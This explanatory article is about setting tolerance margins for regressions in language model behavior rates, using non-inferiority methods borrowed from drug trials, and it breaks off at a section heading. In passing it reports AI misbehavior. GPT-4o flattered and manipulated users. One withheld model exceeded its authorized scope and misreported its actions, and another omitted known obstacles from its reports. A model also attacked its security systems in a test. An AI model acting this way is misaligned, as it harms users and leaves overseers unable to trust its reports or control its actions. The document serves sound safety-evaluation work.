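# Setting tolerance margins for regressions in language model behavior rates

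## What a tolerance margin is and why a release decision needs one

A tolerance margin is the largest worsening in a language model's behavior that its developer will accept when replacing one version of the model with another. Developers update their models often, and an update that writes better code may also flatter users more or invent more facts. To measure this before release, the developer gives the same prompts to the model now in use (the current model) and the proposed replacement (the candidate). A grader, which may be a person or another language model, marks each response that shows the behavior in question, and the share of marked responses is the behavior rate. If the candidate's rate is higher, someone has to decide whether the increase is too large, and a tolerance margin settles this in advance with a written number.

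The idea of a tolerance margin comes from drug trials. A new drug that works no better than the established one may still be worth having because it costs less or has milder side effects, so its maker tries to show only that it is not worse by more than a stated amount. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. In medicine, that amount can be based on earlier trials that compared the established drug with a placebo, because their results indicate how much benefit there is to lose. Behavior rates have no comparable record, so a developer who wants a margin for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what pleases them, has to base it on something else. The developer also has to choose a reference model against which to measure the loss. This is usually the current model, but it could be an older one.

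### Blocked and unblocked releases at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the user results and launched. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which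 took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

No tolerance margin would have caught the sycophancy in this update, because OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and so had no rate to apply a margin to. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI suspected that they caused the problem only in combination. This is a reason to test the finished candidate as well as its parts. The episode could also be read as an argument against numbers, since the testers' vague feeling was right and the metrics were wrong. OpenAI partly accepted that lesson and committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good.

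OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. Once a company measures sycophancy before every launch and lets the result block the launch, a margin is hard to avoid, because some increases will block a launch and others will not. OpenAI's account contains no figure for how large an increase would block one.

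OpenAI did stop a launch on September 28, 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," but her statement as reported there also gave no number for that bar. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont called this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken, which makes this a regression in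 the strict sense.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a collection of test results, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), whose highlights also include a regression. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A decline in honest reporting had helped stop a launch in September, but this one did not stop the November release. There may well be a good reason, such as a much smaller decline or larger gains elsewhere. But without a margin stated beforehand, an outsider can't tell whether the two decisions followed a consistent standard or were separate judgments.

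OpenAI publishes behavior rates for successive models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also mentions strengthened alignment thresholds there, but doesn't give their values. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, xAI and Magic heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks when they assess their models, unlike most other developers. However, a benchmark threshold is not necessarily a tolerance margin. For example, a 10 percent ceiling on deceptive responses would allow the rate to rise from 2 percent to 9 percent in a single update, while a tolerance margin would limit the size of that increase. It is unclear whether any developer has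 published a numerical limit on increases in a behavior rate such as sycophancy.

### From a count of failures to a confidence bound

Suppose a developer gives the current model and a candidate update the same 5,000 prompts. The grader marks 200 of the current model's responses as sycophantic (4.0 percent) and 230 of the candidate's (4.6 percent). Both models are sycophantic on 150 of the prompts. The candidate also has 80 new failures, while the update fixes 50 of the current model's. The net result is 30 more failures, a rise of 0.6 percentage points. The developer needs a tolerance margin to decide whether that rise is small enough to accept.

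That figure describes these 5,000 prompts, but the developer cares about the much larger range of things that users might ask. Another 5,000 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different count. The noise comes from the 130 prompts on which the two models received different verdicts, since the other 4,870 add nothing to the gap. (The 130 are 2.6 percent of all prompts, a share called the discordance rate.) If chance partly determined which way each of the 130 fell, the surplus of new failures over repairs would typically vary by about the square root of 130, which is 11.4 prompts, or 0.228 percentage points. Statisticians call this typical variation the standard error.

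The upper confidence bound is the observed rise plus an allowance for that noise. For a one-sided 95 percent bound, the allowance is 1.645 standard errors, a multiplier that comes from the normal distribution. The upper bound on the rise is therefore 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.228 = 0.975, or about 0.98 point. Subtracting the allowance gives a lower bound of about 0.23 point. The developer looks mainly at the upper bound, because the concern is that the candidate could be more sycophantic than expected.

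The "95 percent" means that if a developer calculated upper bounds this way for a long series of evaluations, about 5 percent of the bounds would be below the true rise. People often misread it as a 95 percent probability that this candidate's true rise is under 0.98 point, which is a stronger claim. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test and verdicts like those of the grader, so it no longer applies if users start asking for different things.

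Using the same prompts for both models makes the bound much tighter. If the developer had drawn a separate set of 5,000 prompts for each model and found the same two rates, the standard error would have been about 0.41 points and the upper bound about 1.27 points. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) explains that when two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, they share much of the chance variation, which cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

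### Three rules for using the margin

After setting a margin and computing the bounds, the developer must still decide which of these numbers has to fall within the margin. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules. Under a point-estimate rule, the developer releases the candidate if the observed rise is within the margin. Under a no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases it unless even the lower bound is above the margin, which would show a rise beyond the margin. Under a non-inferiority rule, the developer releases it only if the upper bound is below the margin, which excludes a rise as large as the margin.

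The no-detected-harm rule, which fits the familiar assurance that tests "found no significant regression," is easier to pass when the evaluation is worse. With few prompts, the bounds are so wide that the lower bound rarely exceeds the margin, and nearly any candidate passes.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which higher scores are better and the candidate's true score is 0.20 below the current model's, four times the tolerated loss of 0.05. The standard error is 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule allows release whenever the observed loss is smaller than about 0.21 (the tolerated 0.05 plus 1.645 standard errors), which happens with probability 0.558. The non-inferiority rule requires an observed *gain* of more than 0.11, which is over three standard errors from the true value, so the probability of release falls to 0.00083. The same arithmetic gives a probability of about 0.067 for the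 point-estimate rule, but it is this low only because the candidate is so far outside the margin. The point-estimate rule would release a candidate just outside the margin nearly half the time.

Developers usually check many behaviors, languages or groups of users, which Zhang and colleagues call slices, and the rules' decisions differ more as the number of slices grows. In one of their simulations, a candidate improved on 31 slices and fell on the remaining one by 0.022, slightly more than the tolerated 0.02. Each slice had 512 test examples, and they repeated the evaluation 20,000 times. The candidate passed the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7 percent of the trials, the point-estimate rule in 40.9 percent and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6 percent.

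With a single slice, the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful candidate in 92.7 percent of trials, and adding slices raised that rate further. The rate rose because an analyst who runs 32 tests expects some false alarms and, as a standard precaution, requires stronger evidence before accepting any one alarm as real. Only an alarm can stop a release under this rule, so requiring stronger evidence stops fewer releases. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction for a single candidate, because the candidate must pass on every slice, and a harmful one would have to pass by chance on the slice where it does harm.

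The loss in the simulation exceeds the tolerance by only 0.002, so releasing such a model is arguably a minor error. In the earlier calculation, however, a model with a loss of four times the tolerance still had a better than even chance of release. The evidence is also almost all synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues tested no language models. This matters little for comparing the rules, because their ranking follows from which bound the developer compares with the margin, whatever kind of model produced the scores.

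The non-inferiority rule also rejects good candidates when test data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with a tolerated loss of 0.03 and only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit. The procedure rejected every proposed update, including a set whose average accuracy was higher than the old model's. A developer that adopts this rule will have to delay some harmless improvements until it has collected more evidence.

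The developer must also set the terms of the test before seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, at the usual 5 percent error level and releases any that passes. At least one passed in 97.5 percent of the trials. When the developer divided the 5 percent among the 100 tests, the figure dropped to 3.0 percent. Choosing the margin late also undermines the test, because a developer who already knows that the upper bound is 0.98 points can propose a margin of 1 point and be certain to pass.

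### What the margin decides for the invented update

Applied to the invented update, the rules give the following verdicts at four possible margins.

| Margin (percentage points) | No-detected-harm rule | Point-estimate rule | Non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | hold | hold | hold |
| 0.5 | release | hold | hold |
| 0.8 | release | release | hold |
| 1.0 | release | release | release |

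These are absolute margins, which limit the rise in percentage points. A relative margin limits the rise as a proportion of the reference rate. At a reference rate of 4.0 percent, a relative margin of 25 percent allows the same 1-point rise.

Suppose the developer uses the non-inferiority rule, as the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest it should. The verdict is then "hold" with a margin of 0.8 point and "release" with a margin of 1.0, for the same candidate, prompts and grader. The developer cannot use statistics to choose between those two margins. The lower bound of 0.23 point is above zero, so the candidate is more sycophantic than the current model, at least on prompts of this kind. The developer still has to decide whether a rise that could be as large as 0.98 point is acceptable in exchange for whatever else the update brings.

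A developer that tolerates no regression at all has still chosen a margin, which is zero. The upper bound on the change in the behavior's rate would then have to fall below zero, so the developer would have to show that the candidate is better than the current model. A candidate with exactly the same true rate as the current model would pass only about 5 percent of the time. A zero margin on sycophancy would therefore block nearly every release meant to fix a coding fault and leave sycophancy unchanged.

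A larger evaluation would not remove the need to choose a margin either. With 50,000 prompts and the same proportions of new and repaired failures, the upper bound would fall to about 0.72 point. The candidate would then pass under a margin of 0.8 point but still fail under a margin of 0.5.

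## Deriving the margin from history: placebo trials and their possible substitutes

Drug regulators derive a tolerance margin from the established drug's past results against placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug makers, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), sets out the steps. A developer with a stand-in for the placebo could follow the same steps to set a margin for a behavior rate.

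### From old trials to a margin of 1.05 points

When a working treatment exists for a deadly condition, a company testing a new drug can't ethically give half of its patients a placebo, so it compares the new drug with the established one. Finding that the two perform alike proves little by itself, because they would also perform alike if neither worked. Old placebo trials show how many deaths the established drug prevents. If switching to the new drug would add fewer deaths than that, the new drug must prevent some deaths too.

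The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The established drug was streptokinase. Pooling all the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase gave an estimate that it lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points. That estimate could have been too high by chance, so the calculation used the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 points. This is M1, a conservative estimate of the whole effect of the established treatment over placebo. The next step was a clinical decision that a new clot-dissolving drug should not lose more than half of the benefit. The preserved fraction was therefore one half, and M2, the margin for the actual trial, was 1.05 points. In general:

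M2 = (1 − preserved fraction) × M1

The INJECT trial compared the two drugs directly. Its results excluded a rise in mortality of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The FDA is stricter about M1, which comes from data, than about M2, which is a matter of judgment. If a trial cannot rule out a loss of M1, there is no assurance that the new drug works at all, and the FDA would rarely accept it. A narrow miss on M2 may be acceptable, for example if the trial rules out a loss of 52 percent of the effect when the planned margin was 50 percent.

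Sometimes past trials don't support any M1. Six large trials published between 1974 and 1980 compared aspirin with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack. Five found fewer deaths on aspirin. In the largest, AMIS, 10.9 percent of the patients on aspirin died, against 9.7 percent of those on placebo. Pooling all six gives an estimated 14 percent reduction in the risk of death, but the confidence interval runs from a 31 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. Because the conservative end of that interval is an increase in risk, the FDA concludes that aspirin can't serve as the comparison drug in a non-inferiority trial with death as the outcome. It also doesn't let a company drop AMIS from the pool merely because its result differs from the others.

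### Adding the errors or combining their squares

The reteplase calculation used the fixed-margin method, which reduces the old trials' results to a single number before the new trial begins. Under the alternative, the synthesis method, the analyst fixes only the preserved fraction in advance and never states M1 or M2 in points. After the trial, the analyst adds the established drug's estimated effect over placebo to the new drug's estimated advantage over the established drug (a negative number if the new drug did worse). The sum is an estimate of the new drug's effect over placebo.

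Both estimates have a standard error, SE_H for the historical trials and SE_N for the new one. The errors are independent because the trials are separate, so the standard error of the sum is √(SE_H² + SE_N²). The fixed-margin method in effect uses SE_H + SE_N, which is always larger. It subtracts 1.96 × SE_H from the historical effect to get M1, then requires the new trial's result to clear that margin by another 1.96 × SE_N. This protects against the case where the old trials overstated the established drug's effect and the new trial overstated how well the new drug compares, each by 1.96 standard errors. Independent errors are rarely both that large in the unfavorable direction, and combining the squares accounts for this.

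When the two standard errors are equal, the fixed-margin method requires the estimated effect to be at least 2.77 combined standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96. This lowers the chance of passing a drug that does nothing from 2.5 percent to about 0.3 percent, if the established drug still works as well as it used to.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's drug regulator, contains a worked example on a scale where higher is better. The established treatment beat placebo by 13 points in the old trials, with a standard error of 1.53, and the new treatment beats the established one by 5, with a standard error of 3.06. The new treatment is therefore an estimated 18 points above placebo, whichever way the standard errors are combined. Adding them gives a combined standard error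 of 4.59 and an interval from 9.0 to 27.0. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 3.42 and an interval from 11.3 to 24.7.

The fixed-margin and synthesis methods can reach the same verdict. The FDA used both to test whether ximelagatran, a proposed alternative to the anticoagulant warfarin, kept half of warfarin's effect in preventing strokes and similar events. To pass, the test statistic had to fall below −1.96. It was −0.62 with the fixed-margin method and −0.79 with synthesis, so ximelagatran failed both tests.

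The FDA prefers the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2. It regards the fixed-margin method's extra strictness as an allowance for anything that has changed since the old trials. The European Medicines Agency objects that nobody can know the size of this allowance when planning a trial, because it depends on the new trial's standard error. The fixed-margin method has an advantage for developers, since it gives them a number they can write down before testing a candidate.

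### What the constancy assumption carries

Both methods depend on the constancy assumption, which is that the established treatment works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. A two-group trial can't check this, because it has no placebo group. In one of the FDA's illustrations, an established drug cures at least 40 percent of patients and a placebo cures 30 percent. M1 is 10 points, and preserving half of that makes M2 5 points. If patients in the new trial respond less well, and the established drug's true advantage over placebo is only 8 points, excluding a 5-point loss still shows that the new drug works better than a placebo, but not that it keeps half of the effect. If the true advantage were only 4 points, a drug with no effect would be within the margin.

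A drug's benefit over placebo may shrink after the trials that established it. ACE inhibitors were shown to help heart failure patients who were also taking diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now commonly take beta blockers and spironolactone as well, and the FDA says it doesn't know whether the earlier effect persists on top of those. With streptokinase, mortality in the placebo groups fell over the years, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives. The FDA therefore assessed a later clot-dissolving drug, tenecteplase, by the ratio of death rates rather than the difference between them.

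Carelessness is a related danger, because missed doses and poor measurement tend to hide differences between drugs. This makes a trial meant to show that one drug is better more likely to fail, but a non-inferiority trial more likely to succeed. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size its assay sensitivity, and considers it essential.

Analysts who doubt constancy can lower M1, which the FDA calls discounting. The FDA advises against routinely halving M1 and asks for specific reasons backed by data. The European Medicines Agency relies more on the preserved fraction, which it expects to be clearly above zero as a safeguard. The preserved fraction thus has two easily confused functions, which are to leave room for error about the established drug's present effect and to express how much of the benefit patients ought to keep.

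### The dispute over the preserved fraction

When the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) objected to M2. Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011) presented the federation's case in *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*. They called the choice of a preserved fraction "subjective" and thought the people making it would often not understand it well. They proposed that a new drug should only have to meet M1. Their article drew on EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, in which the federation predicted that companies would arrive at different values of M2 because they would consult different advisers. EFSPI also asked what M2 should be when the outcome is death, and whether it would have to be zero.

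Another objection was that the requirement depends on the kind of trial. A company that tests a drug against placebo has to show only that the drug's effect is above zero. If it tests the same drug against an established treatment, it has to show that the drug keeps half of that treatment's effect. Huitfeldt and Hummel argued that the requirement should depend instead on whether an effective therapy exists. They added that a drug's approval could depend on which drug was approved first, because a new drug could be better than placebo, and numerically better than the drug already on the market, and still fail.

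EFSPI also observed that identical results could support two opposite labels. If the whole confidence interval lies between no difference and M2, the new drug is inferior by a test of whether it is worse at all, and non-inferior by a test of whether it is worse by too much. The labels sound awkward together but don't contradict each other. The invented update, with bounds of 0.23 and 0.98 point, would receive both under a margin of 1 point.

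Regulators base their case for M2 on the reason for leaving out the placebo. If it is wrong to deny patients an effective treatment for a serious illness, it is hardly better to give them a drug that keeps only a small part of the effect, even if that drug beats a placebo. This also partly answers the complaint about trial design, because companies can generally run placebo trials only where going untreated does no serious harm. The FDA cites a 1995 Clinton administration policy statement that a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible damage or is dangerously contagious.

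The FDA accepts that M2 is a matter of clinical judgment. It also says that preserving half the effect has become usual for heart drugs at least partly because preserving more would make trials impractically large. This supports the critics, since a fraction chosen partly to limit trial size doesn't measure how much benefit patients can acceptably lose. The final 2016 guidance kept M2, and according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA offered no new definition of it.

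EFSPI's members work in the industry that has to meet these margins, but they are right that the preserved fraction is a value judgment and can't be derived from trial results. Their remedy of using M1 alone would be a poor one for a language model. M1 alone is adequate for deciding whether a new drug works at all. A developer has to decide whether an update is good enough to release, and a candidate could be slightly less sycophantic than a model with no protection and still be much too sycophantic.

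### Side effects and the European draft

The European Medicines Agency's draft separates aims that tend to be confused when using M1 and M2. A company may want to show that its drug beats a placebo (absolute efficacy) or that it is not unacceptably worse than an established drug (relative efficacy). The draft also lists "non-inferior safety," which means that a treatment does not unacceptably raise the risk of an adverse reaction. The FDA's guidance excludes safety from its scope.

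If a developer updates a model to write better code and it becomes more sycophantic, the sycophancy is more like a side effect than a loss of efficacy. The closest equivalent in drug regulation is therefore a test of non-inferior safety. For safety margins, the agency asks for a clinical justification rather than a derivation from placebo trials, and gives "an acceptable increase in risk" as an example. Its section on choosing margins has only one sentence on safety and proposes no number or formula for it. The agency says the comparison should usually be with the best available treatment.

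For relative efficacy, the agency also requires a clinical justification. A company may not defend its margin only as a fraction of the established drug's effect; it must also consider what losing that fraction would mean for patients. A large effect over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable, according to the agency. It wants companies to cite trials in which a difference of a given size turned out not to matter, and to consult experts or patients' representatives where evidence is sparse. If a trial of feasible size could meet only a margin that is too wide, the company should admit that it can't demonstrate relative efficacy.

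The two agencies differ on how a drug's other advantages should affect the margin. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency won't let a company widen the margin at the planning stage based on assumed advantages, and prefers to weigh them after the trial has demonstrated them. A developer following the European approach would set the same sycophancy margin whether or not it expected the candidate model to be better at programming, and would consider the programming gains separately when deciding whether to release the model.

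These are still proposals. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* was open for consultation from November 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026, and in August 2026 its page was still labeled "Draft: consultation closed."

### An untreated model in place of a placebo

Regulators have occasionally set margins without placebo trials. For bacterial pneumonia caught outside hospital, the FDA relied on observational records, none more recent than the 1960s. In the two larger studies, 41 and 30.5 percent of untreated patients died. Across all the studies, death rates among patients given antibacterial drugs ranged from about 5 to 17 percent. Nobody could calculate a proper M1 from such records, but the benefit was so large that the FDA considered a margin of about 10 percentage points valid.

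For this kind of reasoning, it requires a good estimate of the recovery rate without treatment, an estimate of the rate with treatment, preferably from several settings, and comparable groups of patients. The two rates must also be far apart. If 40 percent of patients recover untreated and 55 percent recover with a drug, the FDA would not accept 15 points as a margin, because a change in how doctors define the disease could account for the whole difference.

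A model developer could meet most of these conditions more easily than the pneumonia researchers did. The developer could train a version of the current model without the measures that discourage sycophancy and use it as the placebo. It could then test this version, the current model and the candidate on the same prompts, on the same day and with the same grader. The European Medicines Agency describes a trial with three such groups as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients go without an effective treatment. An offline evaluation avoids this problem because no users receive the untreated model's responses. The developer also depends less on the constancy assumption, since it can directly measure the present effect of its anti-sycophancy measures.

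The untreated version would also test the evaluation itself. A grader that can't distinguish the untreated version from the current model is unlikely to detect a worse candidate, so a pass would be little evidence that the candidate is acceptable. A grader that can distinguish them but misses half of all sycophantic responses still halves every measured gap, so a candidate that is really 1.6 points worse appears only 0.8 points worse. Checking assay sensitivity in this way is useful even to a developer who takes the margin from somewhere else.

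A release known to be bad could serve as the anchor instead, and the obvious choice is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI judged that release unacceptable, and millions of people could use it, whereas an untreated version may never leave the laboratory. A margin measured against it would limit how far the candidate could move toward a known failure. The drawback is that it is only one release. The FDA points out that when a drug has only one historical trial, nobody can tell how much the effect varies between trials. It suggests a wider confidence interval, such as 99 percent, as one cautious response.

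### The margin for the invented update

Suppose the untreated version is sycophantic on 600 of the 5,000 prompts, or 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for the current model. The anti-sycophancy measures then remove 8 points. If we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.54 point. The FDA's intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on each side, so M1 is 8 − 1.052, or about 6.9 points. (The first section's bounds used a multiplier of 1.645, for a one-sided 95 percent level.) Preserving half of the effect gives an M2 of about 3.5 points.

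The candidate passes easily, with an upper bound of 0.98 point. At its observed rate of 4.6 percent, it keeps 7.4 of the 8 points, or 92.5 percent of the effect, which would be an impressive result for a drug. But with a large enough evaluation, a candidate could also pass with a true rate of almost 7.5 percent, up from 4.0, and users would then see nearly twice as many sycophantic responses as before.

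The margin is this lax because the anti-sycophancy measures work so well. The table keeps the current model's rate at 4 percent and changes only the untreated version's rate. Each version gets 5,000 prompts, and the margin preserves half of the measures' effect.

| Untreated version's rate | M1 (points) | M2 (points) | Highest rate within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 percent |
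| 8 percent | 3.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 percent |
| 12 percent | 6.9 | 3.5 | 7.5 percent |
| 40 percent | 34.5 | 17.3 | 21.3 percent |

Users have the same model in every row, and a sycophantic answer harms them just as much even if a version they never saw would have given more such answers. Yet the increase in sycophantic answers that the developer may impose on them grows from a tenth of a point to more than 17 points.

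For drugs, this pattern makes sense for M1, because the larger the established drug's effect, the more of it a new drug can lose and still be better than nothing. It makes much less sense for M2, and regulators don't apply the formula mechanically when effects are large. The FDA gives the example of an infection that 10 to 20 percent of patients survive or overcome without treatment and 70 to 80 percent with it. The gap is at least 50 points, and half of that would be 25, but the usual margin in antibiotic trials is 10 to 15 points. The FDA also says that a large effect may call for a stricter M2, partly because a trial of manageable size can then show that the new drug keeps more of the effect.

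The developer could likewise preserve more than half of the effect. The candidate passes if the developer preserves 85 percent, which gives a margin of about 1.04 points, but fails at 90 percent, which gives about 0.69 point. The measurements of the untreated version are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the fractions. They do limit the margin to 6.9 points, because a candidate within a larger margin might have lost all the benefit of the anti-sycophancy measures.

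### Changing prompts, graders and users

The developer loses the advantage of measuring everything at once if it measures the untreated version only once and keeps the resulting margin for later updates. Suppose it replaces its test prompts with more ordinary requests that give a model fewer occasions to flatter. The untreated version's rate might fall to 3 percent and the current model's to 1 percent, so the anti-sycophancy measures would be lowering the rate by only 2 points. Under the old margin of 3.5 points, the developer could remove those measures completely and the candidate would still pass.

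A new grader can have the same effect if it marks fewer responses as sycophantic. The FDA treats the clinical counterpart, a change in how doctors diagnose a disease or record an outcome, as a threat to constancy. The developer can rerun all three models with new prompts and a new grader, but changes among users are harder to deal with because people may start bringing a model different problems, or relying on it more for personal advice, before the test set reflects this.

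The untreated version also becomes outdated once the developer builds a candidate on a newly trained base model, because the two then differ in many ways besides the missing measures. The developer would have to train another untreated version, at some expense, and decide what to leave out. Discouraging sycophancy may involve the choice of training data, the rewards during training and the standing instructions, and these may interact, as OpenAI suspected the changes in its April 2025 update did.

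That decision lets the developer enlarge the margin by removing more safeguards from the untreated version, which raises its rate and therefore M1. A drug company has no similar way to make its placebo worse. A developer that uses a bad release instead can also enlarge M1 by choosing one with a higher rate. If a withdrawn release had a rate of 9 percent on the 5,000 prompts, M1 would be about 4.0 points and M2 about 2.0, instead of 6.9 and 3.5. The FDA forbids companies from searching a range of outcomes for the one with the largest historical effect. A developer would need a comparable rule, such as naming the anchor and the omitted measures before running any of the models.

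### A five-point bound from the gap between models

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, July 2026) used a similar anchor. The researchers asked 47 people to rate ten models' answers to 62 questions, which produced 29,140 ratings. The raters compared each answer with an expert-written reference answer and scored its faithfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the scores into a percentage deviation from the reference. Claude and Gemini deviated by 47.0 and 49.4 percent, and the other eight models by 77.6 to 80.5 percent.

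The researchers wanted to show that those eight models were practically the same, so they used an equivalence test, which resembles a non-inferiority test in both directions at once. The test required a bound on how large a difference could be and still not matter. They chose 5 points because the gap between the two better models and the other eight was 30 to 48 points across subject areas, and they reasoned that a 5-point difference would be an order of magnitude smaller and of negligible practical importance. All 28 pairs of models passed at 5 points, and 24 passed at a stricter bound of 3 points.

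Stating a reason for the bound and trying other bounds is better practice than using a round number without explanation, but the reason is weak. Five points is about a tenth of 48 but a sixth of 30, and it is more than a quarter of the 19.2-point gap that Aledhari and colleagues report for professional knowledge. They describe the bound as pre-specified, but the gap they cite comes from the same ratings as the test, so the justification came after the results unless their pilot study had already revealed the gap. More fundamentally, the existence of two much better models doesn't show that a 5-point difference among the rest is harmless. The same objection applies to the untreated version, because a large distance from it doesn't show that the difference being tested is harmless.

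The reported passes are also difficult to reproduce. Aledhari and colleagues say they used a test that treats each model's scores as a separate sample. Under such a test, their published confidence intervals imply an upper limit of about 6.6 points on the difference between Llama and ChatGPT, which is outside the 5-point bound. Because the two models' scores are closely correlated across questions, pairing them by question would bring that limit below 4.5 points, so the conclusion may well hold under a different test from the one they name.

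The study measured closeness to a reference answer, not how often a model misbehaves, so its 5 points can't be used directly as a margin for sycophancy. Its reasoning can still be applied. In the invented update, the gap between the untreated version and the current model is 8 points. The candidate's upper bound is 0.98, so the developer would hold it if the margin were a tenth of that gap (0.8 point) but release it if the margin were a sixth (about 1.3 points).

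## Taking the margin from run-to-run variation

If a developer trains the same model twice and changes only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), the two models will usually have slightly different behavior rates. The developer would normally treat them as interchangeable. Some researchers therefore base a margin on this run-to-run variation. They argue that a developer who accepts a difference of that size between repeated runs has no reason to reject a new model for a difference that is no larger.

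In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) use such a margin to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. They prefer it to an arbitrary cutoff because it reflects what people already tolerate when they compare humans with one another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) liken retraining a model with a new seed to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. The method needs no old trials and no untreated version of the model.

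### Prompts, responses, graders and seeds

Run-to-run variation has several sources, and a developer can reduce some of them more easily than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two of them:

Total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of prompts. Prediction variance comes from the random sampling of responses, since a model may flatter a user on one attempt and not on the next. Collecting ten responses to each prompt and averaging the verdicts reduces the prediction variance but doesn't change the data variance. Repeated runs on a fixed set of prompts don't measure the data variance either. Even if a model got identical verdicts on every run, a different 5,000 prompts would still give a different rate.

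Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, comparing their overall scores can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many evaluations, Wang found that in such paired comparisons, the noise from sampling responses was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Some of the 130 disagreements in the invented update may therefore come from sampling noise, since the current model's results would also differ on some prompts if it answered all 5,000 twice.

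A language model used as a grader also adds variation. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing how randomly one grader sampled its verdicts shifted its agreement with the reference labels by at most 0.6 point. Replacing its detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points, but the effect differed for other combinations of models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching graders changed about a quarter of the outcomes, as did rewording the grader's instructions without changing their meaning. Repeated grading averages out a grader's random inconsistency, but it can't remove a consistent bias toward high or low scores. According to *CyclicJudge* (2026), such biases accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in benchmark results under default settings.

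A grader's consistent bias largely cancels when the same grader scores both models, but not if the developer replaces the grader between the two measurements. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three graders score the same research proposals. One new version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and another gave 93 percent of the proposals an identical score. All three updates changed the ranking of the proposals more than rerunning the same version did.

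The remaining source is the training seed. Neither more prompts nor a better grader reduces the differences between trained models.

| Source of variation | What reduces it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | More prompts | Repeats on the same prompts |
| Sampling of responses | More responses per prompt, or more prompts | Retraining |
| Grader's inconsistency | Repeated grading, or more prompts | Retraining |
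| Grader's steady leaning | Several graders, or checks against human verdicts | More prompts or repeated grading |
| Training seed | Averaging over more training runs | More prompts, responses or grading |

### How far a new seed moves the results

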